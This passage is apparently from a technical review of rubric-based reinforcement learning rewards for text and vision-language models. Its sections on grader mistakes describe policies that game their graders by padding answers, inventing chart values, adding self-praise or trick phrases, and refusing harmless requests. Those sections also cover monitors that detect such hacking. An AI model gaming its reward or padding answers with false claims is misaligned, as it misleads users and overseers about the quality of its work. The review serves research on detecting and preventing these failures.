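The clearest evidence against plain sums comes from medical advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter text model on a weighted sum of criteria. Its coverage score, which uses criteria written for each example, of the kind that training rewards, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. That score uses separate criteria that physicians wrote and that the training did not use, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

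This happens because a sum gives the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much reward as a correct decision about urgency, and the policy can produce the reminder far more reliably. The researchers tested this incentive by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

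They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the verdicts were combined.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

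ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as one description, and adds a failure clause, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can still compensate for a failed group with the others, and appropriateness remains well below its starting point. Putting every criterion into one group didn't help further. In about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

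Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compare a sum with both a hard and a soft gate. A language model first marks which criteria depend on others. On the chart, "Q2 rose most" might depend on "Q2 is 19". The credit for a dependent criterion is then

credit = s · [p + (1 − p)λ]

where s is the grader's score for that criterion, p is the credit for its prerequisite, and λ is the share that survives if the prerequisite fails. For a strong prerequisite, λ is 0.2. An answer that gives Q2 as 17 but meets the other criteria would keep 1 point each for Q1 and Q4, and 0.4 of the 2 points for its conclusion, for a score of 2.4/5, or 0.48. A correct answer whose reading the grader wrongly rejected would also receive 0.48, so the mistake would cost about half the reward instead of all of it.

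Lv and colleagues trained two text models with each reward and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. One model scored 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with the hard gate and 72.6 with the soft gate. The other scored 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. Their hard gate did worse than the sum even though it cancels only the dependent criteria and would still have given the chart answer 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy verdicts. In 300 cases labelled by people, the soft gate preserved 65% of the dependent credit that answers deserved, and the hard gate preserved 23%.

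In both studies, rewarding each criterion independently did harm, but neither showed that preventing it required an all-or-nothing rule. In the medical experiments, a version of ProRubric with partial credit reached an appropriateness of 36.3, almost the same as the strict version. For image questions, this suggests reducing the credit for a conclusion when the reading behind it is wrong, and withholding all credit only when the grader can check that reading very reliably. Neither study used images, so this is an extrapolation.

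### V-Rubrics

In V-Rubrics, released in August 2026, Tian and colleagues apply a mixed rule to images. They sum the verdicts on most criteria, but a few criteria can cancel the whole reward. The training set has 50,248 examples from 17 existing datasets of charts, documents, diagrams, geometry problems and other images. To select them, the researchers had a policy answer each question eight times and discarded the questions it always got right. All eight answers were wrong on 36% of the remaining examples.

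Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric of about seven items for each example, using the image, question and reference answer. Of the 352,938 items, 59% concern visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the image), 29% reasoning consistency (whether the conclusions follow from what is visible) and 12% instruction following. Essential, important and optional items carry weights from 1 to 5. Pitfall items are met when the answer avoids likely mistakes and hallucinations.

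The grader, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, does not see the image. It receives the answer and one criterion at a time and returns a verdict of 0 or 1. As in AutoRubric, the reward combines the final answer with the rubric score:

R = α · R_answer + (1 − α) · R_rubric

where R_answer is 1 or 0 as before, R_rubric is the weighted share of the positive items that the answer meets, and α is 0.5. If the grader finds that the answer has fallen into a pitfall, both parts become zero. The negative weights on pitfall items therefore have no effect on the size of the penalty.

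For the chart answer that gives Q2 as 17, R_answer is 1 and R_rubric is 0.8, so the reward is 0.9. The misreading lowers the reward by 0.1, half as much as under the rubric sum alone, because half of the reward comes from the final answer, which is correct. If the rubric included the pitfall "gives Q2 as 17", the same answer would get a reward of 0. The penalty for a false claim therefore depends mostly on whether Gemini listed it as a pitfall.

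The version with the best results also tries to direct credit to the relevant part of the answer. With each verdict, the grader returns the sentence that supports it, and the verdict then affects only the words up to the end of that sentence. The advantage of word t is

Aₜ = α · z(R_answer) + (1 − α) · Σⱼ ρⱼ · z(sⱼ) · Mⱼₜ

where z compares a score with the rest of the group, as GRPO does, ρⱼ is the item's share of the total weight, and Mⱼₜ is 1 up to the end of the supporting sentence and 0 after it. If the grader finds no clear sentence, the verdict applies to the whole answer.

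This is less precise than it sounds, because credit runs from the beginning of the answer. Suppose the answer with the misreading states Q1, Q2 and Q4 in separate sentences and ends with its conclusion. In the group of four above, with correct verdicts, the first two sentences have an advantage of +0.59, the third +0.69 and the last +0.63. The failed criterion lowers the advantage of the true sentence "Q1 is 12" as much as that of the false sentence "Q2 is 17". Both sentences still become more likely, because the credit for the correct conclusion and final answer outweighs the penalty.

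Tian and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 874,000 worked examples, then compared reinforcement learning with different rewards. The model trained with the answer-only reward averaged 66.25 across four general and knowledge benchmarks. Adding the rubric as a sum raised this to 67.74, and localised credit raised it to 68.04. The last step also changed how the method compares items across the group, so the 0.30 gain can't be attributed to localisation alone.

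| Benchmark | Released model | After worked examples | Answer-only reward | Rubrics with localised credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and knowledge average (4 scores) | 67.63 | 64.93 | 66.25 | 68.04 |
| Mathematics, chart and logic average (7 scores) | 58.56 | 58.45 | 61.94 | 62.45 |
| MMBench-Dev (general image questions) | 86.08 | 84.79 | 86.94 | 86.51 |
| MathVerse, vision-only version | 47.97 | 47.84 | 52.16 | 49.37 |
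| CharXiv reasoning (charts) | 50.20 | 48.20 | 57.00 | 56.60 |

Answer-only training still scored higher on the last three benchmarks. The largest gap, 2.8 points, is on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, where one might have expected a reward for visual faithfulness to help most. Tian and colleagues suggest that the rubrics omit or give the wrong weight to some of what these benchmarks require, such as exact symbolic correctness.

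The first row needs a further qualification because the worked examples lowered the average from 67.63 to 64.93. Much of the later improvement recovers that loss, and the final model is only 0.41 points above the starting model. Each result comes from a single run, and the answer-only run used different batch sizes. The rubrics may also have helped simply by giving the policy something to learn from on hard questions. When every answer to a question is wrong, the answer-only reward is the same for all of them, but a rubric can still give them different scores.

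V-Rubrics provides evidence that rubrics can improve benchmark accuracy, but not that they reduce ungrounded claims. None of the ten benchmark families in its evaluation measures hallucination directly. They score final answers, which a model can sometimes get right without the image, as Ye and colleagues' experiment with gray canvases showed. The paper discusses dedicated hallucination tests such as POPE and HallusionBench as related work but reports no results on them. It gives one example of better visual faithfulness, in which the rubric-trained model traces a graph that the answer-only model misreads. The researchers also did not train a version without the pitfall veto, so it is unknown how much the veto helps or how much harm it does when wrongly applied.

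### Easy criteria before hard ones

The rule for combining verdicts can also change during training. In *RuCL*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start with criteria the policy usually meets and shift to harder ones later. They argue that a criterion the policy rarely meets gives a noisy signal, and that the policy should master basic skills first.

The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 20 general criteria. They tested these on 2,000 answers from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and kept six that applied to almost every question.

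| Criterion | Share of answers that met it before training | Group |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer describes is visible in the image | 98.3% | Easy |
| Focuses on the relevant part of the image | 99.4% | Easy |
| Answers the question asked | 86.1% | Easy |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning | 91.7% | Easy |
| Reasoning has no gaps or contradictions | 69.4% | Hard |
| Supports inferences with visual evidence | 68.6% | Hard |

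The grader sees the image and the correct answer. The rubric part of the reward is

R_rubric = (1 − λ) · easy + λ · hard

where "easy" and "hard" are the shares of criteria met in each group. λ stays at 0 until the average easy score has been at least 0.9 for 20 training steps in a row. It then rises along an S-shaped curve to 1. The final answer contributes 70% of the total reward and the rubric 30%.

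The average score across seven benchmarks was 57.13% with the answer-only reward, 57.56% with equal weights for all six criteria, 58.41% with a linear increase in λ, and 60.06% with an S-shaped increase. On the three general benchmarks, most of the S-shaped schedule's advantage over the linear one came from counting, where it scored 85.5% compared with 79.5%. The comparison with equal weights is less certain because the published figures conflict. The paper gives an average of 59.29% for equal weights on the three general benchmarks, but the individual scores it lists average 60.85%. If the individual scores are right, the overall average for equal weights is about 58.2%, almost the same as for the linear schedule, and the benefit of ordering the criteria would depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

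The schedule treats the visibility of described objects as an easy criterion, so that criterion's weight falls to zero once λ reaches 1. After that, a policy that invents an object loses credit only if this affects one of the two hard criteria or the final answer. Chen and colleagues report that the easy scores stayed high, but the same grader produced those scores, and its initial pass rate of 98.3% may reflect lenient grading. People who checked geometry solutions for Xiao and colleagues found far more misreadings by an untrained model. The tasks and standards differ, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the grader before removing this criterion.

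A worked solution in the paper shows how little the rubric can lower the reward for a correct answer. The policy reaches the correct length of 20 through invalid geometry and an unexplained final step. Its solution meets three of the four easy criteria and neither hard one. Under the formula, that solution would receive 0.925 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. A solution that meets all six criteria but gives the wrong final answer can receive at most 0.3.

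### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They worked with medical and scientific questions in text, whose rubrics average about 30 and 27 criteria. If mₖ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

R = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

The same selection of criteria applies to all 16 answers to a question, which keeps their scores comparable. At least three criteria always remain, and the method needs no extra grading.

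Criterion dropout is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to appear well organised. The trick earns reward at every step under a fixed rubric, but with dropout it does so only when that criterion is kept.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the policy gets a noisier signal from the lead that rests on one criterion. On average, though, exploiting a single criterion is still rewarded. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not as an established explanation of their results.

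The training grader, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger reference model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. The table gives averages for an 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600. False acceptance is the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the reference model rejected.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical: reference score | Medical: false acceptance | Science: reference score | Science: false acceptance |
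|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

On the medical questions, the best reference score during training was similar with half the criteria dropped (31.5%) and with none dropped (31.2%). Dropout helped later, by reducing how much performance the policies lost after their peak. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave 27.7%, below the result with no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained to represent a good answer. Tyagi and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, scored 27.0%. Almost every configuration was trained only once, so the small medical differences are less certain than the scientific ones.

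Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. A second version, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes.

On a short visual rubric, dropout could remove an important check. The chart rubric has four criteria and at least three must remain, so only one can drop out at a time. When "Q2 is 19" drops out, the answer that gives Q2 as 17 earns full marks. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria from dropout but did not test it. Readings that the answer depends on would be natural candidates for exemption.

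Dropout also cannot penalise claims that the rubric doesn't list. Adding an invented target line to a chart answer leaves its reward unchanged, whichever criteria dropout keeps. All-or-nothing groups had a similar limit in the medical experiments. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer raised the reward by 0.3 points under the sum and lowered it by 1.4 under grouping, where a paraphrase alone moved it by about one point. The penalty reached 5.8 points only with ProRubric, whose failure clauses can explicitly rule out such additions.

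## What training does with a grader's mistakes

A grader that wrongly accepts a few percent of criteria can be good enough for an evaluation. Its mistakes shift the average score slightly, and if two models benefit about equally, the comparison between them is still fair. In training, the policy becomes more likely to repeat any answer that scores above its group's average, even if the score is wrong. One kind of grading mistake can therefore become far more frequent even though the grader never changes.

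### One wrong verdict among eight answers

Suppose the bar chart is a poor scan in which Q1 is hard to read. Seven of eight answers leave Q1 out but meet the other criteria, so each scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The eighth meets the same criteria and adds an invented value, "Q1 is 13". The rubric gives 12, but a lenient grader accepts 13 as close enough, and the answer scores 1.0. The group's mean is 0.825 and its standard deviation is 0.066, so the advantages are

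invented value: (1.0 − 0.825) / 0.066 ≈ +2.65

each of the others: (0.8 − 0.825) / 0.066 ≈ −0.38

If the grader had rejected the invented value, all eight answers would have scored 0.8 and every advantage would have been zero. The entire training signal for this question therefore comes from the mistake. The same mistake would barely affect an evaluation, since only one of 32 verdicts is wrong and the average score is 0.825 instead of 0.8.

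Giving the criterion a smaller weight would not help here. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if the invented value had raised the score only from 0.80 to 0.81, its advantage would still be +2.65. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get +2.47.) More generally, if a share q of the group earns the same undeserved bonus and the answers otherwise tie, the advantages are

with the bonus: +√((1 − q) / q)

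without it: −√(q / (1 − q))

When half of the eight answers invent a value, those answers get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. When seven invent a value, the one that doesn't gets −2.65. When all eight do, every advantage is zero, so this reward does nothing to discourage inventing values. This example is extreme because the answers' other scores are tied. An undeserved 0.2 matters less in a group whose scores already vary widely.

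*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar saturation in text training. The policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation, and the grader could give these responses high scores. At one checkpoint, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the scores could no longer distinguish between responses within those groups.

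### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

A grader's mistakes matter most when it keeps making the same mistake about the same kind of answer. Rewarding one invented visual detail does little harm if the grader rejects the next one.

Consider a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, entirely at random, the average rewards differ by

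J = (1 − b) − a

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the average reward is 0.9 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. The difference, J, is 0.7. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random grading errors on programming tasks, where unit tests provide a reliable reward for comparison. In one experiment, they reversed every test result in a group of programs with a probability of 20%. A reversed group pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but correct groups outnumber reversed ones four to one. The final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors, although the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing results for individual programs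 did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%.

These experiments drew new errors each time a problem came up, so they did not model persistent blind spots. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted the results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each.

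Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built repeatable errors into a grader for decimal arithmetic. One version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives the resulting accuracies. The policy reached 85.6% with a correct grader and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", which it could add without changing its calculation. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy wrote code-like text with a made-up output instead of calculating.

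Another version of the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, such as 13 for 12. By about step 50, the policy's answers were approximately right and the grader was accepting nearly every wrong one. The policy stopped improving because exact answers earned no more reward than close ones.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. In the chart example, a grader that accepted the Q1 criterion at random would credit answers that omit Q1 as often as answers that invent a value, so neither would have an advantage on average. A grader that accepts near misses favours the invented value every time. The perceptual judgment bias that Park and colleagues measured is also systematic, because it favours plausible descriptions that contradict the image.

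### What a weak grader reinforces

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues followed a grader's mistakes through training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific text questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers during training. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the two scores therefore comes from the grading, not the rubric.

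Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. False acceptances made up 10.3% of GPT-4o mini's medical verdicts and 4.8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

To see what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions per subject. They took the criteria that the training grader credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated

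exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the new credit late in training was for criteria that no panel member considered met. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

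The rate can also rise while the number of false acceptances stays the same. If each interval brings 40 false acceptances and 60 genuine ones, the rate is 40%. If the genuine ones fall to 20 because the policy has stopped improving, the rate rises to 67%. But the weak grader's reward curve kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so total undeserved credit must have grown.

Training with the weak grader still produced some real improvement. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

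The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds, using one model to describe each failure and another to classify the descriptions. The study contained no images, so the chart examples below are only illustrative.

| Kind of false acceptance | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | Gives Q2 as 19 and says it rose most | Gives 19 but draws no conclusion |
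| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | Names Q2 as the largest rise | Discusses the rises but names no quarter |
| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | Q2 is 19 | Says Q2 is fairly high |

The weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly identical and hardly changed during training. This suggests remedies such as splitting compound criteria and requiring exact values. The regrading prompt in *OPD Before RL* addresses unstated content by making the grader quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepts. But a quotation shows only that the answer contains the claim, so it would not expose a false value for Q1.

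### When the grading improves but the answers get worse

A stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original policy with answers from the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers overall, without it. On 432 questions there was a clear majority preference under both methods, and on 304 of those the judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the original without it.

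| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of their weight and absence criteria only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

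Longer answers contained more false claims, but not necessarily a higher proportion of their claims was false. When the researchers compared answers to the same question across checkpoints, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy may have added claims at its usual level of accuracy. Claim precision could then stay the same while each answer contained more errors, so an evaluation needs to report both the number and the share of false claims.

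In the comparison without a rubric, the judges still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it makes the judges more likely to prefer the shorter original answers. The study also relies on model judges and only one training run per configuration, and its correlations do not prove that the presence criteria caused the decline. An experiment that changed only the balance between presence and absence criteria would test that directly.

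A stronger grader reduced the damage. In one judge's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one. In science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

### Which mistakes a policy finds first

A grader may have many weaknesses that a particular policy never discovers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a grader that compared each answer with a reference. Some graders accepted replies that contained no solution, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a statement that the answer was correct.

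A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the grader sometimes accepts it. The researchers therefore measured both before training and calculated

exposure = N · p · f

where N is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of answers that use the trick and f is the share of those that the grader accepts. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first trick that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs with two tricks each, the researchers recorded their predictions in advance, and exposure again identified the first one every time.

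The policy exploited the grader only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. This fits the earlier calculation, because an undeserved reward produces a larger advantage when few other answers in the group earn one. An accepted trick received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

The tricks were so rare in the original policy, appearing in only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers, that Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Plausible visual errors don't need to be added this way. If a policy invents a value it can't read in 10% of its answers and the grader accepts 30% of these, the exposure is 256 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 7.7, compared with 1.92 for the lowest exposure at which a main run led to exploitation. That threshold may not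 apply to rubrics, where one criterion is only part of the score, but the calculation suggests that exploitation is more likely to start from common, plausible misreadings than from strange phrases.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a related pattern by adding a known bias to a rubric grader. Their reward was

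biased reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if an answer shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Because the researchers recorded the rubric score separately, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus instead of answering well.

Six of eight runs developed reward hacking, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each of the two datasets, it started earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. A friendly tone in medical answers had almost no association with quality, and the policy began exploiting it at step 68. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, and exploitation began only at steps 460 and 478. With three runs per dataset, the pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds for images, invented detail could spread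 early, because good descriptions also tend to be detailed.

Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

### Noticing the change during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell from the training logs when hacking began. Their agent is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a trick, measures how often the trick appears and narrows down when it began to spread. The agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average.

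Simpler monitors, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, with or without the scores. A single friendly closing line looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when such lines become more common from one checkpoint to the next. Every run in the main comparison involved hacking and had only one bias, so the comparison does not measure false alarms or performance on mixtures of biases.

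Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They give the policy the rubric and let it write answers, then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The average is per token (a word or part of a word). A gap close to zero indicates that the policy now writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

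This signal can show when a policy stops getting better at meeting the rubric, but not when the rubric is incomplete. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original medical policy. Both methods are also limited when the task involves images. An agent that reads only text might notice that chart answers have started giving more exact values, but it could not tell whether those values were right.

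Hacking often develops late, which is why Yang and colleagues regraded answers throughout training in their Rubric Dropout experiments.

### Reward hacking on images

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a primary form of reward hacking in multimodal models, in which the model bypasses the image and guesses from language. Yao and colleagues studied this problem in experiments on versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their main task pairs an image with a request, and the policy must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The rewards are formulas, not rubrics, but they raise the same question of what a policy learns when the scoring checks only part of what matters.

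The simplest reward, R1, uses a risk label and looks for typical refusal phrases.

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

R2 reduces these amounts, no longer favours refusing ambiguous requests, and adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer. R3 adds credit for mentioning things in the image that another model listed in advance, and subtracts credit for words found in neither that list nor the reference answer. All three also include small adjustments for length and repetition.

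The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B evaluated the trained policies' answers on about 320 clear-cut test cases. The reward hacking rate is the share of those answers that it classified as hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3, matching words | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models and a better reward both helped. In a separate comparison, the evaluator rated each answer from 0 to 10 alongside an answer from the same model before reinforcement learning. Training with R1 lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's average rating by 0.98 points, even though its reward rose. Training with R2 raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average rating by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than before.

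Yao and colleagues also report a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among answers that received a higher reward than the earlier model's answer. In several settings it exceeded the overall hacking rate, which they take as evidence that training creates new failures. The measure shows that gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers, but it does not account for whether the earlier model's answer to the same request was also bad. The lower average ratings under R1 are more direct evidence of harm.

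The training algorithm also mattered. In a stress test where one exact refusal sentence earned +5 and most other answers earned −1 or less, hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to GRPO's normalization, which limits the effect of extreme rewards. If one answer in eight earns 5 and the others earn −1, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.0 and the others 0.8. Normalization therefore amplifies very small undeserved rewards as well as restraining very large ones.

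### Two ways to check visual evidence

The forms of hacking in the paper are unnecessary refusals, fixed templates and fabricated visual evidence, such as invented chart details used to support a correct answer. R3 is meant to prevent fabrication, but with word matching it led to a higher hacking rate than R2 at every model size.

The formula suggests why. The credit for visual evidence is

0.5 · 1.5 · √(share of listed items that the answer mentions)

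The lists average about 19 items, so an answer that mentions five of them gains about 0.38, whatever it says about them. "The red bar is taller than the blue bar" and "the blue bar is taller than the red bar" earn the same credit. The penalty has a similar flaw. It lowers the score for a true detail that is missing from the list, but not for a false statement made of listed words.

For charts, Yao and colleagues replaced word matching with a vision-language model that saw the image and judged whether an answer's key claims were grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with R2 to 8.5%, whereas word matching had raised it from 25.5% to 27.7% on the safety task at 2 billion parameters. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the method of checking it is reliable.

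The comparison doesn't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. The researchers tested word matching on safety requests and the vision-language model on charts, so the task changed along with the check. To separate the effects of the two, they would have to run both checks on both tasks.

The chart evaluation was also not independent of training, because Qwen3-VL-235B both checked the evidence during training and served as the evaluator. The paper's evaluation appendix states that the evaluator was never used in training, but the main text and the rewards appendix both describe the same model as the training check for charts. If it misreads certain charts, the policy can learn to repeat those misreadings, and the evaluation will probably miss them. Some of the fall from 10.0% to 8.5% may therefore reflect answers that suit this model. The sampling error is also unknown, because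 the paper does not give the number of chart questions.

On the safety task, the rise of 2.2 points is about seven answers, which could easily be chance. A real effect is more likely because the rate rose at all four model sizes, by between 2.2 and 3.4 points. The result with ambiguous requests included also makes a real effect more likely, since the smallest model's rate was 36.7% with word matching and 30.6% without it.

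The hacking rate is also a poor measure of ungrounded claims. The evaluator's instructions list five signs of hacking, mostly unnecessary refusals, templates and excessive caution. They mention answers that ignore the image but not ones that invent details about it, so a helpful answer with a false visual detail could count as acceptable. The experiment gives some reason to distrust word matching as a reward, but it does not show how either check affects the number of false visual claims.

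### What carries over to images

The eight-answer calculation applies to any GRPO reward, whether the answers describe images or solve equations. Several image experiments have also measured the broader problem of a reward rising while performance stalls or falls. When Yao and colleagues rewarded chart answers only for their format, the reward grew 4.7-fold but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Perception-R1's run with a small text-only grader and RubiCap's self-praising policy are earlier examples.

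The evidence for other conclusions comes only from text. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the rising exploitation rate, the three kinds of false acceptance and the harm from incomplete rubrics on medical and scientific questions. The predictions from exposure come from mathematics, and the tests of log-reading agents come from instruction following and medicine. None of the image experiments described so far tracks undeserved credit for each criterion during training or counts false visual claims as the rubric score rises.

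There are good reasons to expect similar behaviour with images. Many visual rubrics consist mostly of presence criteria, and their graders can also accept a loose match or supply a missing conclusion. The effect could be smaller than with medical advice, because short chart answers leave less room for padding, but it could also be larger. A strong text-only grader can use its medical knowledge to recognise some false claims that the rubric doesn't cover, but it can't use general knowledge to check whether a particular chart has a target line at 18. Replacing a weak text-only grader with a stronger one may therefore help less with visual claims than it did with medical ones.

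## How to test whether a rubric score tracks visual accuracy

Many studies, including Tian and colleagues' evaluation of V-Rubrics, cite accuracy on standard benchmarks as evidence that a visual reward works. These scores are weak evidence of visual accuracy, because models can answer many of the questions without the image and can give a correct answer with a false description of the image.

### Benchmark scores without images

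Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four models that were among the strongest at the time: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro). Each model answered six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, once normally and once with the images removed and the prompt unchanged. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

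Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. In all 24 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was more than half of accuracy with them, so every mirage score was above 50%.

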